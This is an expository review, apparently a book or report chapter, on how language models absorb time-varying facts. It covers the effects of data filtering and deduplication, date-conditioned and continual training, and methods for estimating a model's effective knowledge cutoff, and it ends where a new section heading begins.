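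This fits the formula for undated text given earlier, in which each date's weight depends on how many copies the training set has from that date. If a training set has one copy of the March 2020 text and two older versions, the older versions have two thirds of the weight. Including the March text three times raises its share to 60%. A builder who wants a model to know a particular version may therefore need to repeat it as well as remove the others.

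Nobody seems to have traced copies of a rate table in the same way. A table's old values would be much harder to recognise than a copied Wikipedia article, which is easy to trace because it is long and changes little between versions.

### What quality filters remove

Many aggregator pages never make it into the final training set, because quality filters remove them. Wettig and colleagues tested two filters on the 200-billion-token corpus that they had sorted by format, keeping about 30 billion tokens each time. FineWeb-Edu uses a small model to score how educational a page is. DCLM-fasttext looks for text that resembles a reference collection, which consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table shows how the mix of formats changed:

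| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Content listing | 7.9% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Listicle | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Structured data | 2.1% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |

The cuts are deeper than the percentages suggest because the filtered set is much smaller. Under DCLM-fasttext, product pages fell from 23 billion tokens to about 0.8 billion, and content listings fell from 15.8 billion to about 0.5 billion. The filter kept about 15% of the whole corpus, but only about 4% of the product pages and 3% of the listings.

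Neither filter was designed to remove transient facts, and they miss some. Structured data, such as tables, makes up a larger share of the data after FineWeb-Edu filtering than before. They also don't select for date, so an old tutorial that lists last year's prices can score as well as a new one.

Other filters target feeds more directly. Okazaki and colleagues removed any page on which more than 20% of sentences ended in an ellipsis, because such pages tend to be collections of snippets from elsewhere. After applying their full set of quality filters, they noticed that online shops and similar pages had disappeared. A currency page with many cut-off headlines ending in ellipses might be removed before deduplication.

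Removing these pages improves benchmark scores. The average over nine tests rose from 51.6% without a quality filter to 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu and 55.1% with DCLM-fasttext. But the filtered models were worse at predicting ordinary web text. Their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 12.1 to 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu and 14.0 with DCLM-fasttext. The benchmarks don't test knowledge of recent facts, so a filter tuned to them can discard such facts without lowering the scores.

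### Keeping, replacing or dropping a page

Pages that list the fastest-changing values, such as exchange rates, are rarely worth keeping for those values, because a current source can supply the right one when someone asks. The text around the rate may still be useful, since a good explanation of how exchange rates work stays correct for years. A filter that drops the whole page loses that explanation too.

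Dropping entire formats is riskier for recent events. An election from 2015 is covered in encyclopedia articles, books and later commentary. An event from last month may be covered only in news reports, and a new product may have little more than its own sales page. A filter that removes most news reports and sales pages probably removes a larger share of the corpus's information about its final months than about earlier years. The model would then know less about the period just before its reported cutoff than that date suggests. The results from Wettig and colleagues make this plausible, but don't break down the removed pages by date.

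Whether to keep only the newest copy of a page depends on how long its facts last. Suppose a government page lists the finance minister, and a crawler copied it in January and February, before she resigned, and again in March, after the government had named a successor. If the builder keeps all three copies without dates, the old name appears twice and the new one once. Keeping only the March copy gives the model the right name, which may stay right for years.

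For the euro, keeping only the March copy leaves one outdated rate instead of three. An ideal predictor trained on all three copies would spread its probability over 1.1642, 1.1705 and 1.1583, which at least hints that the rate changes. With only the March copy, it would put nearly all of its probability on 1.1583 and might seem more certain of a rate that is just as outdated. Whether real models behave this way with prices is untested, but the possibility is a reason to be careful about applying a newest-only rule to every kind of page.

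Keeping every version also preserves a record of change. If the dates stay with the text, the three copies together show that the euro rose in February and fell in March. FineWeb stores each page's crawl date in a separate field, so anyone building a dataset from it can still put the copies in order.

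## Training on dated text and updating with newer crawls

A builder who has kept the crawl dates can give them to the model during training. The formula for undated text shows what this could change. Here it is again, with *q* for a question and *v* for a possible answer:

$$P(v \mid q) = \sum_t P(t \mid q)\,P(v \mid q, t)$$

Suppose a museum charges 12 euros for a ticket in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. The training set contains 100 undated copies of its price page: 60 from 2023, 30 from 2024 and 10 from 2025. An ideal predictor trained on these copies assigns a probability of 0.6 to 12 euros, 0.3 to 14 euros and 0.1 to 15 euros. If it always picks the most likely answer, it will give the 2023 price, which appears in the most copies.

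Now suppose that every copy starts with its year. The model can then learn $P(v \mid q, t)$, which is a separate answer for each year, and an ideal predictor gives 15 euros for 2025 even though only ten copies contain that price. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct price. Without the year, the loss can't fall below

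$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90$$

With the year it can fall to zero, so training pushes the model to use the year.

Dates don't help with a price that is newer than the last copy. Suppose the museum raises the price to 16 euros in 2026. The total loss over the 100 dated copies is

$$-60\ln P(12 \mid q, 2023)-30\ln P(14 \mid q, 2024)-10\ln P(15 \mid q, 2025)$$

This sum doesn't depend on the model's answer for 2026. A model that answers 15 euros has the same loss as one that answers 16, so the model can't learn the right answer from these copies. At best, it can learn to be unsure. If such prices last two years on average, the chance that the 2025 price still holds a year later is $e^{-1/2}$, or about 61%, by the lifetime formula given earlier. A well-calibrated model would give 15 euros roughly that probability and spread the rest over other prices.

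In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a series of small chat models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. Each prompt listed three US presidents with the years they took office, then gave the year the next one took office and left the name blank. No model named the right winner of an election after its cutoff. The 2005 model wrote "George W." for the elections of 2008, 2016, 2020 and 2024, and the 2021 model named Joe Biden for 2024. Although every prompt contained the correct year, the models mostly gave names they had already learned.

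Large models trained on ordinary web text also show signs of the blend. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, asked Mistral-7B who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992. It correctly named Nawaz Sharif, but gave the same answer when they changed the year to 1970, 1995 or 2010. When they removed the year from questions about old news, six models still correctly answered between 51% and 61% of the questions they had got right with the year. Some of those questions probably have only one possible answer, so the year wasn't needed. The Pakistan example is harder to explain that way, and the researchers suggest that the model may favour the most popular name.

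### Putting a date in front of the text

Date conditioning means giving the model a date alongside the text, so that its predictions depend on the date. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tried a very simple form of this in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. They took T5, a Google model that learns by filling in blanks, and trained it further on a million news articles from each year from 2010 to 2018. They put a label such as "year: 2014" before each sentence, taking the year from the article's publication date.

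For comparison, they trained one model on the same articles without the label, and nine separate models on one year each. They tested all of them on statements whose missing word changes over time, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ...". The scores are F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with the correct one, on a scale up to 100:

| Training | Facts from 2010–18 | Facts from 2019–20 |
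|---|---|---|
| No label | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine yearly models | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year label | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The gains from the label were modest and depended on the size of the model. Across all years, the label raised the score of a version with 11 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) by 2.1 points, but slightly lowered the score of a version with 110 million.

The unlabelled model got no year in the test either, so it had to give the same answer for every year. Its mistakes resemble those in the museum example. For the head of the UK government in 2011, it gave Theresa May, who took office in 2016, while the labelled model gave David Cameron. The unlabelled model did better on facts that lasted many years and worse on those that lasted less than five.

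No model correctly predicted the facts that changed after 2018. The label raised the score for 2019–20 by helping the model carry over facts that had stayed the same. The labelled model also seems to have learned something about how long facts last. When the researchers moved the year in the question forward, from 2019 to 2029, its confidence fell faster for facts that had changed before than for facts that hadn't. The researchers also wrote 86 questions about the future, and the labelled model was more uncertain about the location of yearly events than about the location of landmarks. They warn that their choice of questions may have biased this small set.

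*Towards Effective Time-Aware Language Representation* (2024) describes BiTimeBERT 2.0, another model trained on news, and reports that adding temporal information in pretraining improved its results on a range of time-related tasks. News suits this method because most articles have one publication date and describe events close to it, though an article from 2018 can describe something that happened in 1995. A single date label would be wrong for some items on a page with many dates, such as the currency page.

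A date label also helps little if the model rarely sees conflicting values close together in training. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, tested this on invented biographies of 25,000 people. Each record starts with a phrase like "In 2010," and gives details such as the person's birthday, university and employer, some of which change over the years. After training on shuffled records, a small GPT-style model answered well about every year tested. When they sorted each person's records by date instead, the model answered well about the years it had just seen but quickly forgot the earlier ones, even though every record still had its label.

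The loss explains why. In the museum example, knowing the year saves 0.90 because copies with three different prices appear together. During a stretch of training that contains only copies from 2025, 15 euros is always right, so the year saves nothing. Zhao and Zhu define the saving for any stretch of training as

$$\min_r L(r) - \min_p L(p) = I(V; Y \mid F)$$

Here *r* predicts the value *V* using only which fact the question is about (*F*, such as one person's employer), while *p* also uses the year *Y*. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the year and the value, or how much knowing the year reduces uncertainty about the value once the fact is known. For the sorted records it was close to zero. Developers who add dates should therefore mix text from different years, because otherwise training will do little to teach the model what the dates mean.

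### Steering a trained model towards one year

Most models have already been pretrained on undated text. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such a model can learn to prefer its newer facts. They built TAQA, a set of 20,148 questions that each had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. The answers came from dated tables in Wikipedia, and GPT-4 wrote the questions, which don't mention a year. The researchers checked 200 of the questions by hand and found 185 sound.

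In one test, LLaMA2-70B, whose training data ran to September 2022, gave answers that were scattered across the years and matched those for 2019 best. Its F1 score was 17.2 against the correct answers for 2022, and 55.9 when an answer counted as correct if it had been right in any year since 2000. Questions had about 16 different answers on average, so lucky matches probably raised the second score a little, but the model still often gave an answer that had once been true.

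The researchers then fine-tuned the model by training it a little more on a small set of examples, 5,000 TAQA questions with their 2022 answers and no dates in the text. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, so the model couldn't repeat answers from the fine-tuning.

| LLaMA2-70B | Score for 2022 | Score for any year |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| With "as of year 2022" and five examples in the prompt | 27.4 | 54.1 |
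| Fine-tuned on answers for 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the latest answer it seemed to know | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning on the 2022 answers raised the score for that year by 62%, while the score that accepts an answer from any year hardly changed. This suggests that the model learned few new facts and became more likely to pick recent ones from those it already had. In the formula, fine-tuning seems to have shifted the weights *P(t | q)* towards 2022 and left the remembered values mostly unchanged. Fine-tuning on answers from random years did not shift the model to recent facts, so practice with the question format doesn't explain the gain.

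The method can't recover a value that the model never learned well. The researchers also fine-tuned copies of the model to answer as of other years and scored each copy against the answers for its own year. The copy for 2019 did best, and even the copies for 2010 and 2015 beat those for 2022 and 2023. They think the training data contained too little text about the latest facts.

In the last row of the table, the model learned to begin each answer with the year its knowledge came from. It scored a little lower for 2022 but gave more answers that had been right at some point. Users can more easily check an old answer that gives its year than one that sounds current.

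Fine-tuning on TAQA changes how old the model's facts are. Van Adrichem and colleagues instead changed the year that a model gives as the current one, by shifting the years in post-training examples.

### Models confined to a period

Another way to stop old and new values from blending is to train separate models on text from different periods. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, trained six models of 480 million parameters each. They took 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, and divided them by crawl date into two-year slices from 2013–14 to 2023–24. For a question about a given year, TiMoE leaves out every model whose slice is later than that year. It then combines the probabilities from the others:

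$$P(v \mid q) = \sum_k w_k\,P_k(v \mid q)$$

Here $P_k$ is the prediction of the model for slice *k*, and $w_k$ is its weight. This is the mixture formula again, except that the builder now controls the weights and can remove the later years.

TiMoE excludes models trained on years after the one in question, but it keeps those for earlier years. Suppose three models had each learned the museum's price for a different year. For a question about 2025, equal weights would give each price a probability of one third. The 15-euro price would no longer be less likely because it has the fewest copies, but it would only tie with the older prices. For a question about 2024, TiMoE would drop the 2025 model and split the probability evenly between 12 and 14 euros. Using only the model for the matching year would give the right price, but that model has much less general training. Faro and colleagues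 therefore also trained a small network to choose the weights for each question.

On 10,063 multiple-choice questions about facts that change over time, the versions of TiMoE with learned weights were about 3% more accurate than three open models with around 3 billion parameters, which had the year in their prompts. On eight tests of general ability, the best versions averaged 49.6%. A single model trained on the whole 100 billion tokens averaged 52.5%, although TiMoE combines six models. A likely reason is that each of the six learned grammar, common sense and everything else from only its own slice of the data, between 8.7 and 24.8 billion tokens.

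Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, avoided such small slices by using more computing power. They trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 100 billion tokens, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The models are intended for finance, where a model trained on text about a crash can appear to predict it in a test on old data. Each model took about 2,000 hours on an A100 chip, for a total of around 24,000 chip-hours. Average scores on general tests were fairly even, at 39.4 for the 2013 model and 41.8 for the 2024 model.

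The post-training data needed a cutoff too, since conversations written by a newer model can contain later facts. For each year, Yan and colleagues had a language model turn that year's web pages into about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs, using only words from the source page and a fixed list of function words such as pronouns and conjunctions. A script discarded any pair that broke this rule. *SciTBERT* (2026), a series of models for scientific text with cutoffs from 2013 to 2025, also uses a separate tokenizer for each year. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and one built from newer text could give the model hints about later vocabulary.

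A strict cutoff doesn't teach a model where its knowledge ends. When someone asked the 2024 DatedGPT model about Claude Code, a product from February 2025, it made up an answer.

DatedGPT and TiMoE both sort pages by crawl date, so a "2015" model can still favor much older facts. Crawl dates are good enough for keeping future facts out of a financial test, but not for training a model that should give 2015 prices.

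Training a model only on text from one period also limits how much text is available. He et al. trained each of their models on 70 billion tokens. They used an automatic judge to compare the models' answers with those of a Qwen chat model of similar size, trained on about 31 times as much text. The judge preferred the 1999 model's answers to Qwen's 12.6% of the time and the 2024 model's 16.8% of the time. The researchers attributed these low rates largely to the difference in data.

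### Continuing training on newer crawls

A developer who wants a model with newer facts usually has to retrain it from scratch on a newer collection of text or continue training the old model, because light fine-tuning may not be enough. *Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reports tests on 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, in which a gap between the age of the pretraining data and the test data hurt performance and fine-tuning did not overcome this. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that the gap hurts performance more when a model trained on older web text is tested on newer text than the other way round.

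In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of retraining models and continuing to train them. Their more than 150 experiments used 114 Common Crawl snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024. Each model first trained on 110 billion tokens from the oldest snapshot, then on the later snapshots in order. The longest runs used 440 billion tokens in total, which left about 2.9 billion for each update. They removed near-duplicates only within each snapshot, partly to keep updated pages on which only a few key facts had changed.

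Training only on the newest snapshot makes a model gradually worse at predicting older text, which researchers call forgetting. A common remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old data back into each update. Li and colleagues compared several versions of it. They measured each model's loss on ordinary web pages from each month, relative to that of a model trained from scratch at the end on all the snapshots together. In the table, lower is better, and a negative number means that a model did better than the one trained at the end:

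| Method, with 3 billion parameters | Total tokens | Earlier months | Month of latest update |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Equal share for every month so far | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Half new, half old | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half new, half old, with ever smaller steps | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Seven models trained from scratch | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 |

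A loss of 0.082 means about 8.5% higher perplexity on old pages. Giving every month an equal share nearly removed that loss, but by the last update the newest month made up less than 1% of the training text. An even split between new and old data was a better compromise. In the version with smaller steps, each update changed the model a little less than the one before, which also protected older knowledge.

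That version roughly matched the seven retrained models on earlier months and beat them on current ones, with 2.6 times less computing. It did better on current months partly because the retrained models appeared only about every two years and were often out of date when tested, while the continued model got every snapshot. Continued training also saves computing only if a developer needs all those versions. A developer who needs just one model in July 2024 would do better to train it from scratch. The last of the seven retrained models used only 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continued run, and had a slightly higher average on 22 tests of general ability, 50.6 against 49.3.

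No method solved the museum's problem with 2026. Every version in the table had an average loss of at least 0.145 across all the months after its latest update.

Replay can also make a model worse on subjects that change quickly. When half the training text came from old snapshots, the models got better at predicting mathematics answers and the documentation for NumPy, a programming library from 1995, but worse on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, and PyTorch, a library from 2016. Most of the early snapshots contain nothing about PyTorch, so replaying them leaves less room for text that could cover it. Old price pages may do more harm, since they contain wrong values instead of just omitting the subject, but Li and colleagues didn't test prices.

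Adding dates to the text could make replay safer. Suppose the newest snapshot lists the museum's price as 16 euros and the replayed pages all list 15. If a model sees the two prices equally often without dates, nothing in the text favors the new one. With dates, the model can learn each price as correct for its own time.

Dhingra and colleagues found some support for this when they updated their news models with a mix of articles from 2019 and older ones. The model without date labels learned the new facts but got worse on the old ones. The labelled model got only slightly worse on the old facts as long as new articles made up no more than 60% of the mix. With an even mix, it needed 10,000 further steps to match a labelled model trained for 300,000 steps on all the years. Those models started from an existing T5 and learned only from news, so the reduction in training steps may be smaller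 for a general web model. Li and colleagues did not add dates to their training documents but suggest it as future work.

They also mainly measured loss on whole pages. A lower loss shows that a model has adapted to newer text, including its style and topics, but not which old facts it has replaced. They tried tests based on correct answers but found the results too noisy.

### Training in date order

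Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) measured models' factual knowledge more directly in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*. They trained two models with 6 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens each from Common Crawl. They trained one on snapshots from 2018 to 2025 in date order, and the other on snapshots from 2020 to 2024 in shuffled order, which is the usual practice. They added no dates to the training text. They then asked the models about 7,000 questions on facts that change, such as who coached a basketball team in a given year. Each question had four options, and most of the wrong ones were correct for another year.

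The shuffled model did best on facts from 2015 and 2020. On facts from 2024, it scored close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing, although its data included that year. The researchers suggest that it favoured older facts because later snapshots keep repeating them. Several open models from other developers also did worse on recent facts. The ordered model scored about 38% on facts from 2024 and 2025, and 32% on facts from 2020. By the end of training, the two models did about equally well on general tests.

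The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two models saw different ranges of years. But versions of the ordered model saved after each year's data also did best on facts from shortly before their own cutoffs, so the order was probably a major cause. Training in date order gives the newest copies more influence, even when older copies outnumber them, because no later data overwrites them.

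The order of the training data may also influence which year a model treats as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year at which a model switches from "was" to "will be" changes with the data from one pretraining stage to the next.

Learning newer facts made the ordered model forget older ones, and two attempts to prevent this did not work well. In one, the team split the last stage of training evenly between text from 2025 and text from 2020. The model recovered a little of its older knowledge but got worse on facts from 2021 to 2025. In the other, the team averaged the parameters of models saved in different years. Every average did worse than the final model on every year from 2018 to 2025.

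This may not contradict the good results for replay in TiC-LM, because the experiments differ. Li and colleagues replayed old data throughout training and measured loss on whole pages. Fabre and colleagues added it only at the end and asked about particular facts in particular years. Old, undated pages can help a model predict old text in general while making its answers about which coach belongs to which year less certain.

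Zhao and Zhu studied what happens when someone later changes a single fact in a model. They used their invented biographies to train models of three sizes, with and without dates, in date order and shuffled. They then taught each model a correction, for example that a person's employer in 2020 was PepsiCo and not Google. They did this by training a small set of added parameters until the model gave the new value a higher probability than the old one. These are the median numbers of training steps for such corrections:

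| Parameters | Dates in the text | Date order | Shuffled | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | no | 51 | 88 | 42% |
| 110 million | yes | 53 | 73 | 27% |
| 682 million | no | 49 | 118 | 58% |
| 682 million | yes | 54 | 87.5 | 38% |

The models trained in date order were easier to correct in every case. To explain this, Zhao and Zhu estimate the number of steps as

$$N \approx \frac{D_0}{\eta A \lVert g_0\rVert_1}$$

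$D_0$ is the old value's initial log probability minus the new value's. The denominator is the speed at which training closes this gap. It depends on the learning rate $\eta$, a fitted constant $A$, and the size of the initial gradient $g_0$, which is how strongly the first example of the new value pushes on the model's parameters.

For the 682-million-parameter models without dates, the gap was 1.10 times as large after training in date order, but the gradient was 2.40 times as large. The formula therefore predicts about 54% fewer steps, close to the observed 58%. For the smallest models with dates, it predicts 49% fewer steps, but the actual reduction was 27%. Across all the models, predicted and observed steps have a correlation of 0.91, but the formula is only a rough guide for any single comparison.

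The table also shows that shuffled models with dates needed fewer steps than shuffled models without them, possibly because a dated correction has to change the answer for only one year. But only the models with dates were given dated corrections, so this part of the comparison doesn't separate the effect of dates in the training text from the effect of dates in the corrections.

Zhao and Zhu then tried to keep the advantages of both orders by shuffling the records up to 2020 and sorting each person's records from 2021 to 2024 by date. The model answered well about both the past and the present. Correcting it took 16% to 44% fewer steps than correcting a model trained on fully shuffled records, and damaged fewer facts about other people.

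They also continued training Gemma-2-9B, an existing Google model, on a similar mixture. Its accuracy on questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%, and it needed about 1.3 times fewer steps per correction than before. The model had just trained on records containing those facts, so the high accuracy is less surprising than it looks.

Real web text is much messier than these records, which use about fifty fixed sentence patterns for each kind of detail and always have the right year. But the method doesn't require a builder to identify pages that describe the same fact. Zhao and Zhu sorted only within each person's records and left different people in random order. Training on recent snapshots in order of crawl date would similarly put the copies of each page in order, so the museum's 15-euro copies would come last. An article that a website copied years ago and never updated would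 still be in the wrong place, because its crawl date is recent even though its facts are old.

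## Measuring how old a model's knowledge is and what year it assumes

Fabre and colleagues knew which snapshots their models had learned from, and in what order. People who use a model usually know only its reported cutoff, if the developer gives one. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot. For Nemotron 3 Ultra it found two dates, September 2025 for the pretraining data and May 2026 for the post-training data.

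Even an accurate cutoff doesn't show how well a model knows the months just before it, or which year the model treats as the present. Researchers have tried to measure both by comparing models on text from different years, finding the version of a changing text that a model predicts best, or testing what year the model assumes it is. The results can differ widely. The training data for OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters ran to December 2023, but one method dates the model to September 2018 and another to January 2029.

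### How much performance an old model loses

The most direct approach is to train a model on text from one period, test it on text from another, and see how much worse it does. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on eight tasks with dated examples. One task was to tell from a tweet whether a US politician was a Republican or a Democrat, and another was to predict the star rating of a restaurant review.

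They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on examples from different periods and tested all the copies on the same period, to separate the effect of the training period from the difficulty of the test. If one model scores lower on tweets from 2019 than on tweets from 2016, the later tweets may be harder. But if a copy trained on tweets from 2016 scores lower on the 2019 tweets than a copy trained on tweets from 2019, the difficulty of the tweets can't be the reason.

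Let $S_{t' \to t}$ be the score of a model trained on period *t'* and tested on period *t*. Luu and colleagues define

$$D(t' \to t) = -(S_{t' \to t} - S_{t \to t}) \times \text{sign}(t' - t)$$

The sign makes a loss negative when the training data is older than the test and positive when it is newer, so losses in both directions follow one rising line. The line's slope is the number of points lost per period of mismatch. Suppose a model scores 80 with training data from the test year, 74 with data from the year before and 75 with data from the year after. The values of *D* are then −6, 0 and 5, and the best-fitting line has a slope of 5.5. The temporal degradation score is the average of these slopes over all test periods.

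This score was 7.72 for the politicians' tweets and 0.26 for the restaurant reviews, so it depends heavily on the task. The researchers also tried to repair old models with further pretraining on unlabelled text from the target year. These are the scores on tweets from 2020:

| Further pretraining | Fine-tuned on labelled tweets from 2015 | Fine-tuned on labelled tweets from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 78.0 |
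| Tweets from 2015 | 47.5 | 76.9 |
| Tweets from 2020 | 50.8 | 78.3 |

Further pretraining on 2020 tweets recovered 2.4 points, while new labelled examples recovered almost 30. Further pretraining helped more on a task about scientific terms, but nearly all of that gain came from seeing more scientific text, whatever its date. A model fine-tuned on abstracts from 1980–99 scored 57.2 on abstracts from 2010–16. With further pretraining, it scored 66.8 when the added papers were from 2010–16 and 66.4 when they were from 1980–99.

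The score can mislead because it mixes changes in the world with changes in the task. In 2015, the Republican tweets in the data outnumbered the Democratic ones by more than two to one, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A classifier that learned to favor the Republican label will make more mistakes in 2020 even if the language hasn't changed.

Later studies separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning more clearly. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained four 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then fine-tuned and tested the models on five of the tasks from Luu and colleagues. Each year of mismatch between the fine-tuning data and the test data lowered scores by 2.84 points on average, compared with 0.41 points for each year of mismatch in the pretraining data.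 In a model with only 20 million parameters, the pretraining effect was 0.08 points, so tests on very small models can miss it.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* reports results more favourable to recent text. The researchers further trained pretrained models on scientific text from a single year and tested them on text from the following year. Training on the most recent year always gave the best result for medical abstracts, and did so in 12 of 18 cases for scientific preprints. In a separate test on software vulnerabilities, using labelled examples only from the latest year raised accuracy on the next year by an average of 2.63 points.

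The same researchers also pretrained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three web corpora. They measured the excess loss, $L(s,t) - L(t,t)$, where $L(s,t)$ is the loss of a model trained on year *s* and tested on year *t*. The excess loss grew smoothly with the distance between the years. Part of that growth may come from changes in the crawl rather than changes in the world. In 2017 Common Crawl widened its coverage, and the number of websites in the corpora doubled or tripled in one year.

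All of these experiments need several models trained in the same way on data from different periods, which only a developer or a well-funded laboratory can produce. Anyone else can only plot one finished model's score against the date of the test questions, and that curve is hard to interpret. For example, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did better on questions about later news in a set covering 2007 to 2020 and worse at predicting the citations of later papers in a set covering 2012 to 2025, but neither trend shows where the models' knowledge ends.

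An old test can make a model with newer knowledge look worse. In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) trained small models on Common Crawl pages from 2013, 2016 and 2020 and tested them on a popular benchmark made of news sentences from 2011. The models did worse the further their training data was from 2011.

### Finding the version a model knows best

To put a date on a finished model's knowledge, one can show it many dated versions of the same text and see which it predicts best. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

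$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Suppose a ten-token sentence gives the museum's ticket price, which was 14 euros in 2024 and 15 in 2025. The two versions share nine tokens, and a model gives each of those a probability of 0.5. It gives "14" a probability of 0.6 and "15" a probability of 0.1. The perplexity is then 1.96 for the 2024 version and 2.35 for the 2025 version. This difference comes entirely from the price token, and the lower perplexity for 2024 means the model's knowledge matches that year better.

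Cheng and colleagues applied this idea to the monthly versions of about 5,000 Wikipedia articles that they had collected, a set they call WIKISPAN. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version of every article.
2. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and average the rest. This removes accidents, such as an article that spent one month as a redirect to another page.
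3. Rescale the monthly averages so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, because raw perplexities from unrelated models aren't comparable.
4. Find the month with the lowest value. This is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The method doesn't need the training data, but it needs the probability of every token, which in practice limits it to models with open weights. It gave consistent results with as few as 100 articles. It also gave the same date for every size of Pythia tested, up to 12 billion parameters, although the smaller models' curves were bumpier.

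The minimum isn't always sharp. The curve for FalconRW, a model trained only on RefinedWeb, stays low from late 2019 to early 2021, with its lowest point around January 2020. Cheng and colleagues therefore advise reading an effective cutoff as a spread of dates.

For *New York Times* articles, which nobody revises, the researchers instead looked for the month in which perplexity started to rise, because a model trained on older articles should predict unseen newer ones less well. They used 500 articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. For models trained on the Pile, the rise came in early 2020, when the Pile's last crawl ended.

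The Pile models also matched their reported date for Wikipedia. GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia all had a clear minimum at March 2020. Models that relied more on Common Crawl had minimums that were years too early, because old copies of articles outnumbered new ones in their training text. FalconRW's minimum was about three years before its data ended in early 2023. When van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the procedure on newer models, the estimate for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was May 2019, although its data ran to December 2023.

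Llama 3.1 may still know things from after May 2019, because the minimum only shows which versions of the articles it fits best on average. If a corpus contains many copies from 2019 and one from 2023, the best fit may well be 2019, even though the model has also learned something from the 2023 copy. The date also applies only to Wikipedia, and the same model may have learned exchange rates from quite different years. The original WIKISPAN ends in April 2023, so it can't return a later date, however new the model is. Testing a 2026 model properly would require newer versions of the articles.

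### Dating a model through its answers

Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, so testers have to ask questions. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. They checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713 that people could hardly have answered before the event, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The same language model scored each answer from 0 to 2. An algorithm then searched the scores, ordered by event date, for abrupt drops in the average.

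| Model | Developer's cutoff | Abrupt drops |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | August 2024 | January 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | mid-2024 | September 2023 |

Several models have two drops. The researchers suggest that these models may have had a broad first round of training that ended around the earlier date, followed by a smaller amount of newer text. A single reported cutoff would not show this. The test's dates are not fully reliable, though, because it partly measures how many facts a model can hold. Two Gemma 3 models with the same reported cutoff got different dates.

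It also partly measures how readily a model answers. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions about events before February 2023, 47% of those between its two drops and 95% of those after December 2024. Post-training can teach a model to decline questions about recent events, even events that were in its pretraining data, which makes its knowledge look older than it is.

Asking a model for its own cutoff is even less reliable. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year before the cutoff its developer states, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, almost three years before its developer's date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) measures what models know separately from what they say they know, by scoring them on 2,226 facts and asking in separate prompts whether they know each one.

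The wording of a question can also change the result. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which replaced many old place names. With no date in the prompt, 12 of 16 models answered with only the old arrangement at least 89% of the time for one group of places. Many models that have learned about the reform still give the old answer by default. A plain question therefore understates what they have learned, while a question that names the reform overstates how current their answers will be for someone who just types an old address. Testers need both kinds of question to measure what a model has learned and what its users will get.

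According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge can also extend a few months past its reported cutoff, since developers don't guarantee that date. The release date is a firmer limit, unless the company later adds newer information to the system prompt.

### The year a model assumes

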